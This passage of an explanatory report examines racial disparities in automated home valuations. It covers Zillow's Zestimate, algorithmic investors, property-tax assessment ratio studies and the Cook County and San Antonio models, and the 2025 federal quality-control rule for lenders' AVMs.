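Most of the error has gone by the resale, because each step passes on only part of it. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a market of 10,000 similar homes and raised the Zestimates by an average of 20%. Prices returned to normal within about 60 simulated weeks. The simulated recovery is probably too quick, because a higher asking price affects the sale only by raising the Zestimate and has no direct effect on what buyers offer.

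They also looked for fading in actual sale prices. In the first weeks of the pandemic, buyers in some ZIP codes paid unexpectedly high prices relative to asking prices, and buyers in others paid unexpectedly low ones. Among homes listed in May and June 2020, sale prices were 4.7% higher in the first group than in the second, other things equal. For homes listed in September and October, the gap was 1.7% and no longer statistically significant.

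Both tests involve a single disturbance, whereas a racial bias in a model would recur. Suppose Zillow's model valued the invented house at 10% less than its last sale price every time because of its location. Each lower sale price would lower the next estimate, and the sale price would settle at about $284,000, roughly 5% less than buyers would otherwise have paid. A tester would correctly report that the estimates were 10% below the sale prices but would miss the fall in sale prices.

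### Why listed homes make a model look better

Zillow says it uses asking prices in its estimates, and the effect is clear in Fu and colleagues' data. In Pittsburgh, the average Zestimate was 12% below the average asking price before homes went on the market and 2% below it soon afterward. In Boston, the difference shrank from 6% to less than 1%.

Some of the improvement comes from new facts in the listing, such as an extra bathroom. But the asking price also reflects the judgment of a seller and an agent who have been inside the house, so when a model copies that price, part of its accuracy comes from their knowledge. That helps explain why Zillow's median error is about four times as large for unlisted homes, which have no asking price to copy.

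Testing a model only on listed homes could hide most of a racial gap in its errors. Suppose a model undervalues unlisted homes by 10% in Black neighborhoods and 4% in white ones, and sellers everywhere ask 2% more than they get. Once the homes are listed, the model moves its estimates three quarters of the way to the asking price. The average error becomes −1% in Black neighborhoods and +0.5% in white ones. A tester who used only listed homes would measure a gap of 1.5 percentage points, while the gap for unlisted homes is 6.

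A tester therefore needs estimates saved before the homes were listed, and Zillow's website does not supply them. Each home's page has a graph of past Zestimates, but Zillow produces it by running old data through its newest algorithm. The graph's values can be very different from those the owner saw at the time, and Zillow may have trained that algorithm on later sales, possibly including the sale being tested.

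Fu and colleagues also found that Zillow is more likely to hide an estimate that is far from the asking price. This probably protects buyers and sellers from bad estimates, but it removes some of the largest errors from the test, as does leaving out homes that a vendor declines to value.

### Studies of the Zestimate and race

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction*, cite two studies of racial bias and the Zestimate. The first is Guangli Lu's 2019 paper, *How Machine Learning Mitigates Racial Bias in the US Housing Market*. Almajed and colleagues describe the bias Lu found as "relatively small" but give no number, so their description can't be compared with the errors measured in Atlanta or Chicago.

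*Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (Yu, 2020) covers 120,482 properties sold in the Philadelphia area between May 2017 and May 2019. Yu found that sale prices responded to changes in a home's Zestimate even when the cause was unrelated to the home. People seemed to rely on the estimate more when their own information made it harder to agree on a price.

A published estimate could help a Black seller when a buyer offers less because of the seller's race. The seller can point to the estimate, which may make it harder for the buyer to insist that the house is worth less. Yu concludes that relying on the Zestimate "might mitigate" racial disparities by providing less biased information. The argument is strongest for price differences between similar homes on the same street, since the estimates would already include a discount that buyers apply to a whole neighborhood.

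According to Fu and colleagues, earlier research on how the Zestimate affects prices largely relied on Zillow's history graphs. Studies that use these graphs may be measuring how people responded to estimates they never saw.

*Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, a later study by Fu, Huang and three colleagues, compared rich and poor neighborhoods. It covered 4,027 properties in 140 Pittsburgh neighborhoods, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes*. The researchers built a mathematical model of buyers' and sellers' decisions to work out who gains from the Zestimate.

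They found that buyers and sellers both gain on average. A seller with a better idea of what a house is worth can turn down a poor early offer they might otherwise accept, and wait for a buyer who wants the house more. The Zestimate was less accurate in poor neighborhoods, but people there gained more from it because they had been less certain about home values.

A valuation model can have larger errors in a group of neighborhoods and still help people there more, if they would otherwise know even less. This is a good reason not to treat an error gap as a measure of harm. But the study doesn't settle the question about race, because the gains come from the researchers' model of the market and the study did not compare neighborhoods by race. It also classified a neighborhood as poor if its Zestimate was below $130,000, according to the Rotman School of Management, so a neighborhood could count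 as poor partly because Zillow undervalued it.

### What happened when investors used algorithms to buy homes

The best evidence that algorithms can change racial price gaps comes from investors who used private models to decide which houses to buy. Raymond (2025), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, studied 6.7 million sales of single-family homes in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee from 2009 to 2021. Raymond identified 35 companies that used algorithms to choose houses, including Invitation Homes and Amherst Residential. Together, the 35 companies bought about 122,000 homes in the sample.

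Algorithmic investors needed property records that a computer could read, and the 400 counties in the study put their records online at different times. The timing had little to do with local incomes or housing conditions. Before a county digitized its records, these investors bought almost no homes there. Within three years of digitization, they were buying about 2% of all homes sold. They largely ignored homes whose records the county had not yet scanned, even when similar homes nearby had records online and were being bought, so it is unlikely that a local boom attracted them.

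Raymond then compared similar homes sold in the same year and the same census block group, an area of about 700 homes. Black and Hispanic sellers received about 5.8% less than white sellers before digitization and 3.2% less afterward.

| Buyers | Gap before digitization | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| People buying a home to live in | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Investors without algorithms | 8.9% | 1.9% |
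| Investors with algorithms | Almost no purchases | Not statistically different from zero |

Algorithmic investors bought too few homes to narrow the overall gap by themselves. Most of the change came from people buying homes to live in, who started paying minority sellers more. Competition is the most likely reason, because the gap narrowed mainly for homes with digitized records, the ones that algorithmic investors might bid on. Prices rose by about 5% for minority sellers and 2% for white sellers. Raymond does not estimate how many of the buyers who paid these higher prices were Black or Hispanic.

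Part of the original gap may have reflected real differences between the homes. The gap was 7% when Raymond compared homes within a census tract, 5.8% within a block group and 2.9% within a single block, using the sales that could be located that precisely. This decline is consistent with location explaining some of the gap.

If minority sellers' homes were worse in ways the data did not capture, algorithmic investors may have overpaid for them. Raymond tested this in two ways. In a sample of 35,000 sales matched to photographs, accounting for how the homes looked from outside reduced the gap only from 5.9% to 5.1%, and adding interior photographs changed little. But the photographs came from current Zillow listings, so some may show a house years after the sale, when a new owner had renovated it. The second test is more convincing. Algorithmic investors made no less reselling homes bought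 from minority sellers than reselling homes bought from white sellers, and they did not report spending more to improve the minority sellers' homes.

*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (Ranade, 2026) misreports these findings. It cites a 2024 version of Raymond's paper as evidence that models used by companies such as Zillow and Redfin can "compound already disproportionate effects on housing values in Black-majority neighborhoods". But Raymond studied investors' private models, not published estimates, compared sellers within neighborhoods, and found that the racial gap narrowed. Ranade also credits the Urban Institute with finding that AVMs systematically undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods, although the institute's 2020 study found no such pattern.

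iBuyers are companies, such as Opendoor, that use automated models to make quick cash offers. The University of Washington (2024) described research in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which found that iBuyers on average paid Black and white sellers more equal prices than individual buyers did, largely because they paid white sellers significantly less. An audit that measured only the racial gap would show an improvement even if Black sellers gained nothing.

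### Whether the results apply to lenders' models

Public estimates have probably narrowed racial price gaps slightly more often than they have widened them, but the evidence is weak. Yu's findings suggest a narrowing, and the Pittsburgh study shows how less accurate estimates could still help disadvantaged sellers. Raymond's results are stronger, but they concern companies that were prepared to buy the houses, and a cash offer puts much more pressure on other buyers than a published estimate does. None of this evidence shows that prices in Black neighborhoods have moved closer to prices in white ones. Raymond's method could not have detected such a change, because it compared only homes in the same block group.

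There is even less reason to expect lenders' models to narrow the gap. An owner normally doesn't see a lender's valuation before choosing an asking price, and other buyers can't use it to decide what to bid. It can still lower the sale price if it comes in below the agreed price and the buyer asks for a reduction. A home equity loan involves no sale, so no buyer can correct the valuation, which affects how much the owner can borrow.

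Zillow's estimates may still affect lenders' models through the sale prices of homes whose owners consulted Zillow before listing. If a low Zestimate led an owner to accept $289,000 for a house worth $300,000, a lender's model would be trained on the lower figure.

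## Property-tax models in San Antonio and Cook County

Outsiders can test property-tax valuations more easily than those of lenders or Zillow. A tax assessor has to value every home, so the test doesn't leave out homes that are hard to value. The values are public, and tax rolls preserve the original figure for each year, whereas Zillow's website shows recalculated ones. Some assessors also publish their models. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, releases its assessment data and the details of its model.

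*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) reports that few counties publish sales and assessments in a form researchers can use, so national studies rely on data brokers. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used an AVM. The rest used tables that give a dollar amount for each feature of a home, comparable sales that staff picked by hand, or other methods. The survey was not representative, but national studies of assessments clearly test these older methods as well as models.

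Overvaluation is the harmful error here because a local government calculates an owner's tax by multiplying the home's assessment (the assessor's valuation) by the tax rate. An owner's share of the tax depends on how the home's assessment compares with others in the same area. If an assessor valued every home 10% too high, the government could lower the rate and collect the same amount from each owner.

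### How assessors check their valuations

Assessors check their work with ratio studies. These studies start by dividing the assessor's value for each sold home by its sale price, which gives the home's valuation ratio.

The coefficient of dispersion (COD) measures how widely the ratios vary:

COD = 100 × average absolute difference between the ratios and the median ratio ÷ median ratio

The price-related differential (PRD) shows whether cheap homes have higher ratios than expensive ones. It divides the ordinary mean, which counts every home equally, by a weighted mean, which counts every dollar equally:

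PRD = mean ratio ÷ weighted mean ratio

weighted mean ratio = sum of the values ÷ sum of the sale prices

Suppose one home sells for $100,000 and another for $500,000. The table shows two ways an assessor could be off by 10% on both.

| | Cheap home overvalued | Cheap home undervalued |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the $100,000 home | $110,000 | $90,000 |
| Value of the $500,000 home | $450,000 | $550,000 |
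| Mean ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted mean ratio | 0.933 | 1.067 |
| COD | 10 | 10 |
| PRD | 1.07 | 0.94 |

A PRD above 1 indicates regressive valuation, in which cheaper homes are valued higher relative to their prices. The COD is 10 in both columns because, like absolute error, it does not measure direction.

If these two owners owe $6,000 in tax between them, accurate values would split it into $1,000 and $5,000. With the values in the first column, the owner of the cheap home pays $1,179, which is 18% too much. The assessor overvalued that home by only 10%, but also undervalued the expensive home, which raises the tax rate for both.

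The profession's standards body is the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO). Its *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), a draft revision of its voluntary guidance, gives a normal COD range of 5 to 15 for housing, and a PRD of 0.98 to 1.03 can indicate good equity. Both columns of the table pass on COD and fail on PRD. This combination seems common. The Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) reported that 9.8% of the property categories it tested in 2025 failed its COD standard, while 43.2% failed its PRD standard.

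A very low COD can be a sign of sales chasing, in which some assessors revalue a home when it sells and leave its neighbors' values alone. The sold homes then have nearly perfect ratios, but those ratios are little help in judging how accurately the unsold homes are valued.

Under the draft, assessors should also compare neighborhoods, which is close to what a test for racial patterns requires. The typical ratio in each neighborhood should be within 5% of the ratio for the whole area, but a neighborhood fails only if the gap remains after allowing for sampling error in both figures. In IAAO's example, a neighborhood with a median ratio of 0.85 passes in an area where the median is 1.01. So a neighborhood with few sales could have badly wrong assessments for years without failing.

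IAAO now wants assessors to rely mainly on a new measure, the Vertical Equity Indicator, which compares the median ratios of the cheapest and most expensive groups of homes. The two medians should differ by no more than 10% of the overall median. In the draft's demonstration data of 54 sales, the difference is 48.5%, with the expensive homes overvalued relative to the cheap ones. The PRD for the same sales is 0.993, well within its range, so the choice of measure can determine whether an assessor passes. IAAO had not yet adopted the indicator as official guidance when it released software for testing it.

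### How noisy sale prices can imitate regressive valuation

An accurate assessor can also fail the PRD test because some buyers pay too much and others get a bargain. Suppose two identical houses are each worth $200,000, and the assessor values both correctly. An overeager buyer pays $240,000 for one, and a seller in a hurry accepts $160,000 for the other. The ratios are 0.83 and 1.25, so the house with the lower price has the higher ratio. The weighted mean ratio is 1.00, but the simple mean is 1.04, so the PRD is 1.04 and the assessor looks regressive.

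If the two buyers' prices had been off by only 10%, the PRD would have been 1.01. Ordinary bargaining therefore doesn't explain very high PRDs, but it does make values slightly above 1 hard to interpret. According to a State of Nebraska history of the measure, IAAO warned of this kind of bias in its first standard, in 1980, and treated a PRD between 0.90 and 1.10 as inconclusive.

Comparing neighborhoods by race mostly avoids the problem, because a house that sells cheaply by chance stays in the same neighborhood. Some distortion can remain if prices are noisier in Black neighborhoods, since noise alone raised the mean ratio in the example to 1.04. Testers can reduce this distortion by using median ratios or log ratios.

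### The racial gap in assessments

Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, used logarithms to compare the assessments of Black, Hispanic and white owners across the country. They took tax and sales records from 2003 to 2016 and found the owners' race by matching the homes to federal mortgage records. Their data covered 6.9 million homes across every state except California, where Proposition 13 strictly limits assessments.

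Legal targets for assessments vary from place to place. Georgia sets them at 40% of market value, for example, and Cook County at 10%. Avenancio-León and Howard therefore compared homes only if their owners paid tax to exactly the same set of governments, such as the same county, city and school district. All these homes should have the same ratio in a given year. The basic regression was:

log of assessment − log of sale price = taxing jurisdiction and year + owner's race or ethnicity

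The table shows how much higher the ratios were for minority owners than for white owners, first across the whole jurisdiction and then in smaller areas.

| Homes compared within the same | Black owners | Black and Hispanic owners together |
|---|---|---|
| Taxing jurisdiction | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Census tract | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Block group | 5.9% | 4.9% |

The gap added $300 to $390 a year to a typical minority owner's tax bill. Avenancio-León and Howard found higher ratios for Black owners in 610 of the 671 counties with enough data to test, and the difference was statistically significant in 391. Ratios were significantly lower for Black owners in eight counties.

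About half of the gap comes from differences between neighborhoods. The assessors' values reflected home features about as well as market prices did, but reflected neighborhood features much less. If two identical houses sell for $300,000 and $240,000 because buyers avoid one neighborhood, an assessor who ignores the neighborhood values both at $300,000. At a tax rate of 1.4%, each owner pays $4,200, which is $840 more than the second owner would pay if taxed on the market price.

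The owner of the cheaper house might welcome that $300,000 valuation when applying for a home equity loan. Giving similar houses the same value regardless of location can therefore help owners in Black neighborhoods borrow, but also overtax them.

General regressivity explains some, but not all, of the gap between neighborhoods, since Black and Hispanic owners have cheaper homes on average. Berry (2021), in *Reassessing the Property Tax*, found that assessments relative to price were about twice as high for the cheapest tenth of homes in a jurisdiction as for the most expensive tenth. But when Avenancio-León and Howard compared tracts with similar home values, the gap still grew with the Black or Hispanic share of residents, in both cheap and expensive areas.

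The other half of the gap is between neighbors, and it is harder to explain because assessors rarely know an owner's race. Appeals are one likely cause. In Cook County, Black and Hispanic owners were less likely than their neighbors to appeal an assessment and less likely to win if they did, and they typically got a smaller reduction when they won.

Sale prices are another possible cause. If minority sellers got less for equally good homes, their ratios would be higher even with accurate assessments. Avenancio-León and Howard tested this by following homes that sold more than once, and found that Black and Hispanic sellers received 2% to 3% more than white sellers. Raymond's study of algorithmic investors found the opposite, with minority sellers initially receiving 5.8% less than white sellers nearby. A discount that large would be enough to explain the whole gap between neighbors. The repeat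 sales are probably the better evidence because they compare a house with itself, although the house may have been renovated between sales.

Part of the gap may have little to do with the valuation method. Some places reuse the same assessment for several years while prices change, and 17 states cap how fast assessments can rise. In a second paper, *Assessment Caps and the Racial Assessment Gap* (2022), Avenancio-León and Howard found that caps were associated with smaller racial gaps, even though caps might be expected to favor owners in expensive areas with fast-rising prices. One reason was that prices had risen slightly faster for the Black and Hispanic owners whose assessments were capped.

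### Cook County replaces its model

Cook County's experience shows that adopting a model doesn't by itself make assessments fair. Its old system already used regression models, and ProPublica reported that an independent study in 2018 found their valuations outside the industry's target range. The Lansing Journal's *Cook County Assessor’s Office releases Civic Consulting Alliance study* (2018) reported that a $100,000 home in Chicago had only an even chance of an assessment equivalent to between $75,000 and $125,000. It also reported that the owner of a $600,000 home paid tax at a rate 24% lower than the owner of a $300,000 home.

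Fritz Kaegi was elected Cook County assessor in 2018 and hired data scientists to rebuild the system. Since 2019 the office has used LightGBM, a program for gradient boosting. The new model also takes more account of a home's exact location. In Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023), Kaegi credits this change with removing about half of the earlier bias. His account fits national evidence that assessments respond too little to location.

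Christopher Berry, the University of Chicago economist who documented the national pattern, evaluated the reforms in 2025. The Cook County Assessor's Office reports his main results in *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025). Homes at every price level were within 10% of their correct share of the tax. The office says owners of the cheapest 70% of homes paid $1.9 billion less than they would have under the old system. The Real Deal (2025) instead describes $1.9 billion as the amount the old system shifted onto less expensive homes from 2010 to 2018. Smith and colleagues, who include Berry, say only that the saving is over $1 billion. The exact saving is therefore unclear, but all three sources report that owners of cheaper homes gained.

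These results show how errors vary with price, but not with race. If the new model still overvalued homes in Black neighborhoods but undervalued equally cheap homes in white ones, the errors could cancel out in the average for cheap homes. Since the county publishes its data, a tester could check this by grouping the same ratios by tract.

Homeowners in Black neighborhoods have also seen sharp increases in their assessments since the reforms. *Brace For Impact* (Quig and Nitkin, 2025) reported that assessments had doubled for 37,000 homes in historically neglected neighborhoods on Chicago's South and West Sides. Experts and county officials attributed this partly to investors' purchases. If prices there had doubled, the assessments were right. But if investors mostly bought houses to renovate and resell, the model may have used the prices of renovated houses to value unrenovated ones nearby.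 A ratio study could miss this error because the unrenovated houses have not sold.

The Cook County Board of Review, a separate elected body, can then change the assessments on appeal. According to the Cook County Assessor's Office, the board's reductions for commercial buildings shift 3% to 4% of the tax base onto homes each year. In *Assessor Kaegi, South and West Side Community Leaders Urge Legislature* (2025), the office also blamed these reductions for tax increases in late 2025 that hit Black and Latino neighborhoods hardest. The assessor has an interest in blaming the board, but a tester still needs the values from before and after appeals to separate the model's errors from the board's decisions.

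Researchers will now depend on a new assessor to keep the model and data public. Quig (2026) reports in *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board* that Patrick Hynes, who left the office in 2020 frustrated with Kaegi's leadership, beat him in the March 2026 Democratic primary. Hynes won the general election in November, according to WTTW News' *Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens* (2026).

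### Whether accuracy and fairness improve together

Smith and colleagues argue that fairer property-tax models are seldom less accurate, although computer scientists often expect a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. For property taxes, fairness means that valuations are not regressive.

The reason is that a model with little information tends to predict values near the average. In this invented county, the first model uses only the average sale price, while the second also uses each home's floor area.

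| Sale price | Value from the average alone | Value with floor area added |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | $260,000 |
| Mean absolute error | 44% | 18% |
| PRD | 1.22 | 1.09 |

The first model overvalues the cheap home and undervalues the expensive one. Adding floor area to the model spreads out the valuations, which reduces the error and the regressivity.

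Smith and colleagues also use algebra to show when this happens. They measure regressivity by how the log of the ratio changes with the log of the sale price. If two models have the same average error in logs, the difference in fairness between them is proportional to

increase in the variance of the valuations + decrease in the mean squared error

A more accurate model is therefore fairer unless its valuations are so much more bunched together that this outweighs the gain in accuracy.

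Appeals can have the opposite effect, lowering the average error while raising the PRD. Suppose an assessor values two $500,000 homes at $550,000 and $450,000, and two $100,000 homes at $110,000 and $90,000. The PRD is 1.00. If only the owner of the first home appeals and gets the value corrected to $500,000, the average error falls from 10% to 7.5%, but the PRD rises to 1.02. This example is realistic because in Cook County from 2021 to 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

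To find out which pattern is more common, Smith and colleagues used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 counties, about 95% of the total. They trained models on earlier sales and tested them on the latest year. In the first experiment, they built two simple regression models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three facts about each home and the other using every fact available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

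In the second experiment, they tried to improve on the assessments already in use. They trained one random forest on the existing assessment and the date of sale, and another on the same information plus census data about the surrounding block group, which included income, education and unemployment but not race. Of 1,619 counties in states without assessment caps, 238 had significant changes in both accuracy and fairness, and both improved in 229 of those. The nine exceptions included Washington, D.C., and Queens in New York City.

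This is strong evidence that the two goals seldom conflict, but it doesn't mean census data would help almost everywhere. In 85% of the counties in the second experiment, the researchers could not show that both accuracy and fairness had changed. They also caution that conflicts may be more common where assessors already use good models.

Smith and colleagues found that existing assessments were regressive in 98% of counties. That share is probably too high, because noisy sale prices make almost any assessor look regressive by the study's measure. But the same noise affects both models in a comparison, so it is unlikely to explain the improvements.

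Race was a secondary question in the study. In block groups where more than about 30% of residents were Black, adding census data lowered assessments on average, and in most others it raised them. Accuracy also improved by a slightly larger percentage in predominantly Black areas. Smith and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they had no data on individual owners' race.

Lower valuations in Black neighborhoods would reduce tax bills there. If a lender added the same census data to its model and its valuations fell too, owners in those neighborhoods could borrow less, even though the model had become more accurate. An advocate for these owners might reasonably support adding the data to the tax model but oppose adding it to the lender's.

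Smith and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring assessments to match appraisals or sale prices when these exist. Owners who want a high valuation for a loan would then also be taxed on it. But the IAAO warns against updating only the homes that have sold, which it calls sales chasing. This could leave neighbors with identical houses paying different amounts of tax.

Better information would be a less disruptive improvement. Assessors generally can't see inside homes, but appraisers often can. In July 2025 the National Association of Counties asked FHFA to release the property details in its database of millions of appraisals, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *National Association of Counties passes Assessor proposal for federal property data* (2025).

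### Six models in San Antonio

In San Antonio, Almajed and colleagues tested whether some types of model treat neighborhoods more evenly than others, and whether standard methods for reducing bias work. The study covered 232,057 homes, using values from the Bexar Appraisal District, the local tax office. The researchers trained six models on 2021 data to predict the percentage change in a home's value from one year to the next, then tested them on 2023 data. The inputs included facts about the house and census data on the neighborhood, but not race or ethnicity.

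Almajed and colleagues judged the models by two common definitions of fairness. Independence means a model's predictions are unrelated to the group a home belongs to, so homes in Hispanic and non-Hispanic neighborhoods would have the same distribution of predicted increases. Separation allows predictions to differ between groups if the actual outcomes differ. Among homes whose values rose by 5%, for example, the predictions should have the same distribution in both groups.

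Suppose home values rise by 8% in white neighborhoods and 4% in Hispanic ones. A model that perfectly predicts both increases satisfies separation but not independence. A model that predicts 6% for every home satisfies both separation and independence, yet a tax office that used it would overvalue homes in the Hispanic neighborhoods and undervalue homes in the white ones, so neither measure can replace a comparison of signed errors.

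Independence was a reasonable goal in San Antonio because the actual changes in 2023 were almost unrelated to ethnicity. The table compares neighborhoods with and without a non-Hispanic white majority, using one of the study's four measures of independence. A score of zero means a home's predicted change is unrelated to its group, and the actual changes scored 0.03. The last two columns show the scores after applying each method for reducing bias.

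| Model | Original | Correlation remover | Reduction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Basic neural network | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| TabNet, a neural network for tables | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GRU, a simpler relative of LSTM | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

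The two sequence networks did best on this measure and were also the most accurate, which is consistent with Smith and colleagues' argument. The random forest scored worst, although it was only slightly less accurate. Almajed and colleagues found that the XGBoost model's most important inputs included neighborhood unemployment, the share of renters and the share of very cheap homes, all of which can act as proxies for race or ethnicity.

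The correlation remover changes the data before training, using a linear formula to subtract the part of each input that is correlated with the protected group. The method produced no real improvement overall. A likely reason is that it removes only linear relationships, so trees and neural networks can still recover the group from combinations of inputs.

The reduction method sorts the outcomes into bands and, during training, penalizes the model when its predictions place one group in a band more often than the other. On average, this improved the medians of the independence measures by about 23% and those of the separation measures by 6%. The smaller effect on separation is expected, because the penalty targets independence.

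Those medians come from 18 tests, six models with three neighborhood groupings each, and don't show that the reduction method failed badly in some of them. On the independence measure in the table, the method improved ten results and worsened seven. It helped XGBoost, the basic neural network and GRU with every grouping, and hurt the random forest with every grouping. On another independence measure, where 1.00 means no bias, the median improved from 1.17 to 1.04 while the mean worsened from 1.25 to 1.45. The method made most of the models slightly more accurate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice where fairness had deteriorated.

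### Limits of the San Antonio test

The study's biggest weakness is that it treats the tax office's valuations as the homes' true values. Almajed and colleagues reason that the office aims for market value, but national evidence shows that assessors often miss it, especially in minority neighborhoods.

Predicting yearly changes makes this problem worse. Suppose a home is worth $200,000 and the tax office values it at $220,000. The next year it is worth $210,000 and the office values it at $231,000. Both values rose by 5%, so a model that predicts 5% has no error in this test. The owner still pays tax on a value that is 10% too high. If the office overvalued every home in Hispanic neighborhoods by 10% each year, the study could not detect it.

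The yearly changes may also partly reflect tax law, because Texas is one of the 17 states that cap increases in assessments. If the researchers used capped values, the models were learning which homes had reached the cap as well as how the market was moving.

The results for Black neighborhoods are especially uncertain. Only 5,893 of the homes, or 2.5%, are in majority-Black tracts. Since a tract has about 4,000 residents, these homes may come from only a few tracts, and every home in a tract has the same census data. The scores are correspondingly erratic. With this grouping, the correlation remover worsened LSTM's score on the independence measure in the table from 0.16 to 0.34 but improved GRU's from 0.25 to 0.16, even though the two models are closely related.

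The study also uses an unusual comparison group, counting a tract as white-majority whether or not its white residents are Hispanic. About 70% of the homes in that group are in tracts where non-Hispanic white residents are not a majority, so the test mostly compares Black neighborhoods with Hispanic ones.

Cook County would be a better place to compare these models and methods. It has far more homes in majority-Black neighborhoods, and its public data would let researchers test the valuations against sale prices.

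## The federal quality-control rule for automated valuation models

Federal regulators have advised lenders since 2010 to check the AVMs they use. A rule that took effect on October 1, 2025 requires lenders to have quality controls for any AVM they rely on to value a borrower's main home. These must include controls designed to comply with laws against discrimination. Each lender decides how to test the model, so the rule doesn't settle disputes like the one between the Urban Institute and Veros over which errors count.

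### From the Dodd-Frank Act to October 2025

Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The act set four quality-control standards for AVMs and let regulators add any other factor they thought appropriate.

Regulators took 14 years to finish the rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) consulted small lenders and published a report on their concerns in May 2022. Six agencies proposed the rule in June 2023 and received about 50 comments. According to ABA Banking Journal (2024), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the CFPB and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the final version first. The Federal Reserve, FHFA and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) followed in July 2024. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on August 7, 2024. Some commenters had asked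 for 18 months or two years to prepare, but the agencies allowed just under 14 months.

Lenders must "adopt and maintain policies, practices, procedures, and control systems" that hold their AVMs to five standards:

- The estimates deserve a high level of confidence.
- The data are protected from manipulation.
- The lender seeks to avoid conflicts of interest.
- Someone tests and reviews random samples.
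- The model complies with the discrimination laws that apply.

The first four come from the Dodd-Frank Act. The agencies added the fifth, the nondiscrimination factor.

Each agency enforces the rule for the institutions it regulates, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general also have a role. One commenter worried about private lawsuits because the CFPB put its version of the rule in the regulation for the Truth in Lending Act, and that act lets borrowers sue. The CFPB replied that its authority for the rule came from a different statute, which suggests the agency did not expect such suits to succeed.

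The CFPB published a compliance guide for small lenders in October 2024. In June 2026, its page on the rule still had the first version of the guide and showed no amendments.

### Which valuations the rule covers

The rule binds mortgage originators and secondary market issuers, but not the vendors that build most of the models. Originators include almost any person or company paid to take mortgage applications or negotiate loan terms, but generally not companies that only service existing loans. Secondary market issuers are companies that turn mortgages into securities, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, warned both groups that the rule could apply to them.

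The rule requires mortgage originators and issuers to have quality controls when they use an AVM to help decide whether to make, change or end a mortgage, or for certain decisions about mortgage securities.

| Use of an AVM | Does the rule apply? | Who needs the controls |
|---|---|---|
| A bank sets the size of a home equity loan | Yes | The bank |
| A bank cuts an owner's home equity credit line | Yes | The bank |
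| A bank employee prepares an evaluation, a less formal valuation than an appraisal | Yes | The bank |
| Fannie Mae decides whether to waive an appraisal | Yes | Fannie Mae |
| A bank checks a completed appraisal | No | – |
| A licensed appraiser uses an AVM while preparing an appraisal | No | – |
| A bank tracks the value of homes behind its existing loans | No | – |

The rule covers only homes that are the borrower's principal dwelling, so it excludes vacation homes. It applies to manufactured homes even if they are not attached to land. It generally does not cover Zillow's published estimates or assessors' tax valuations because they are not used to decide loans.

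The rule doesn't apply when a bank runs an AVM every year on all the homes behind its credit lines just to monitor them. It does apply if the bank then uses those same valuations to cut the credit line of an owner whose home seems to have lost value.

The exemption for checking appraisals is harder to defend. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover these checks, partly so that lenders would identify discriminatory valuations. The agencies replied that the statute concerns models that determine a home's value, and that the appraisal, not the review, determines it. But lenders generally review appraisals before giving final approval to a loan. If an AVM undervalues homes in Black neighborhoods and makes accurate appraisals there look too high, the lender may question those appraisals or order second ones, and the rule would not require any controls over the AVM.

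For appraisal waivers, the agencies made Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responsible for their own AVMs. Commenters had pointed out that lenders couldn't check these models because the two companies don't disclose their data, methods or tests. One commenter also wanted borrowers to receive the valuation behind a waiver, but the agencies said this was outside the rule's scope.

A separate regulation generally requires lenders to give applicants a copy of any written valuation, including an AVM's, but only for first-lien loans, which have first claim on the home. Home equity loans often have only a second claim, so an owner whose loan depends entirely on an AVM may have no right under that regulation to see the estimate.

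### Why the agencies added a nondiscrimination factor

ABA Banking Journal described the rule as part of the Biden administration's wider effort against appraisal bias. In the Federal Register, the agencies accepted that AVMs could reduce human bias because they arguably involve less discretion than appraisals. But they were concerned that a model could repeat past discrimination in its data. A single biased model could also do widespread harm because it values so many homes.

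Discrimination law already applied to AVMs. The agencies cited the Fair Housing Act, which covers appraisals, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers every aspect of a credit transaction. They noted that the credit law also prohibits discrimination based on the racial makeup of the neighborhood around the home. Comparing an AVM's errors across neighborhoods is therefore relevant to compliance.

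The fifth standard adds a separate duty to have controls. A lender with no procedures for preventing discrimination by its AVM would break the rule even if nobody had shown that the model discriminated, but a racial gap in the model's errors would not by itself be a violation. Because the standard refers to "applicable" laws and does not define discrimination, the changes to disparate-impact law in 2025 and 2026 also affect what it requires.

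The agencies argued that the new factor was closely related to three of the original four, all except conflicts of interest. Two of these links are sensible, since a model with biased data or assumptions deserves less confidence, and a lender could include fair-lending tests in its random reviews. The agencies' third claim, that discriminatory assumptions may also be a form of data manipulation, is less convincing because manipulation normally means that someone has interfered with the data.

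### The choice of test is left to the lender

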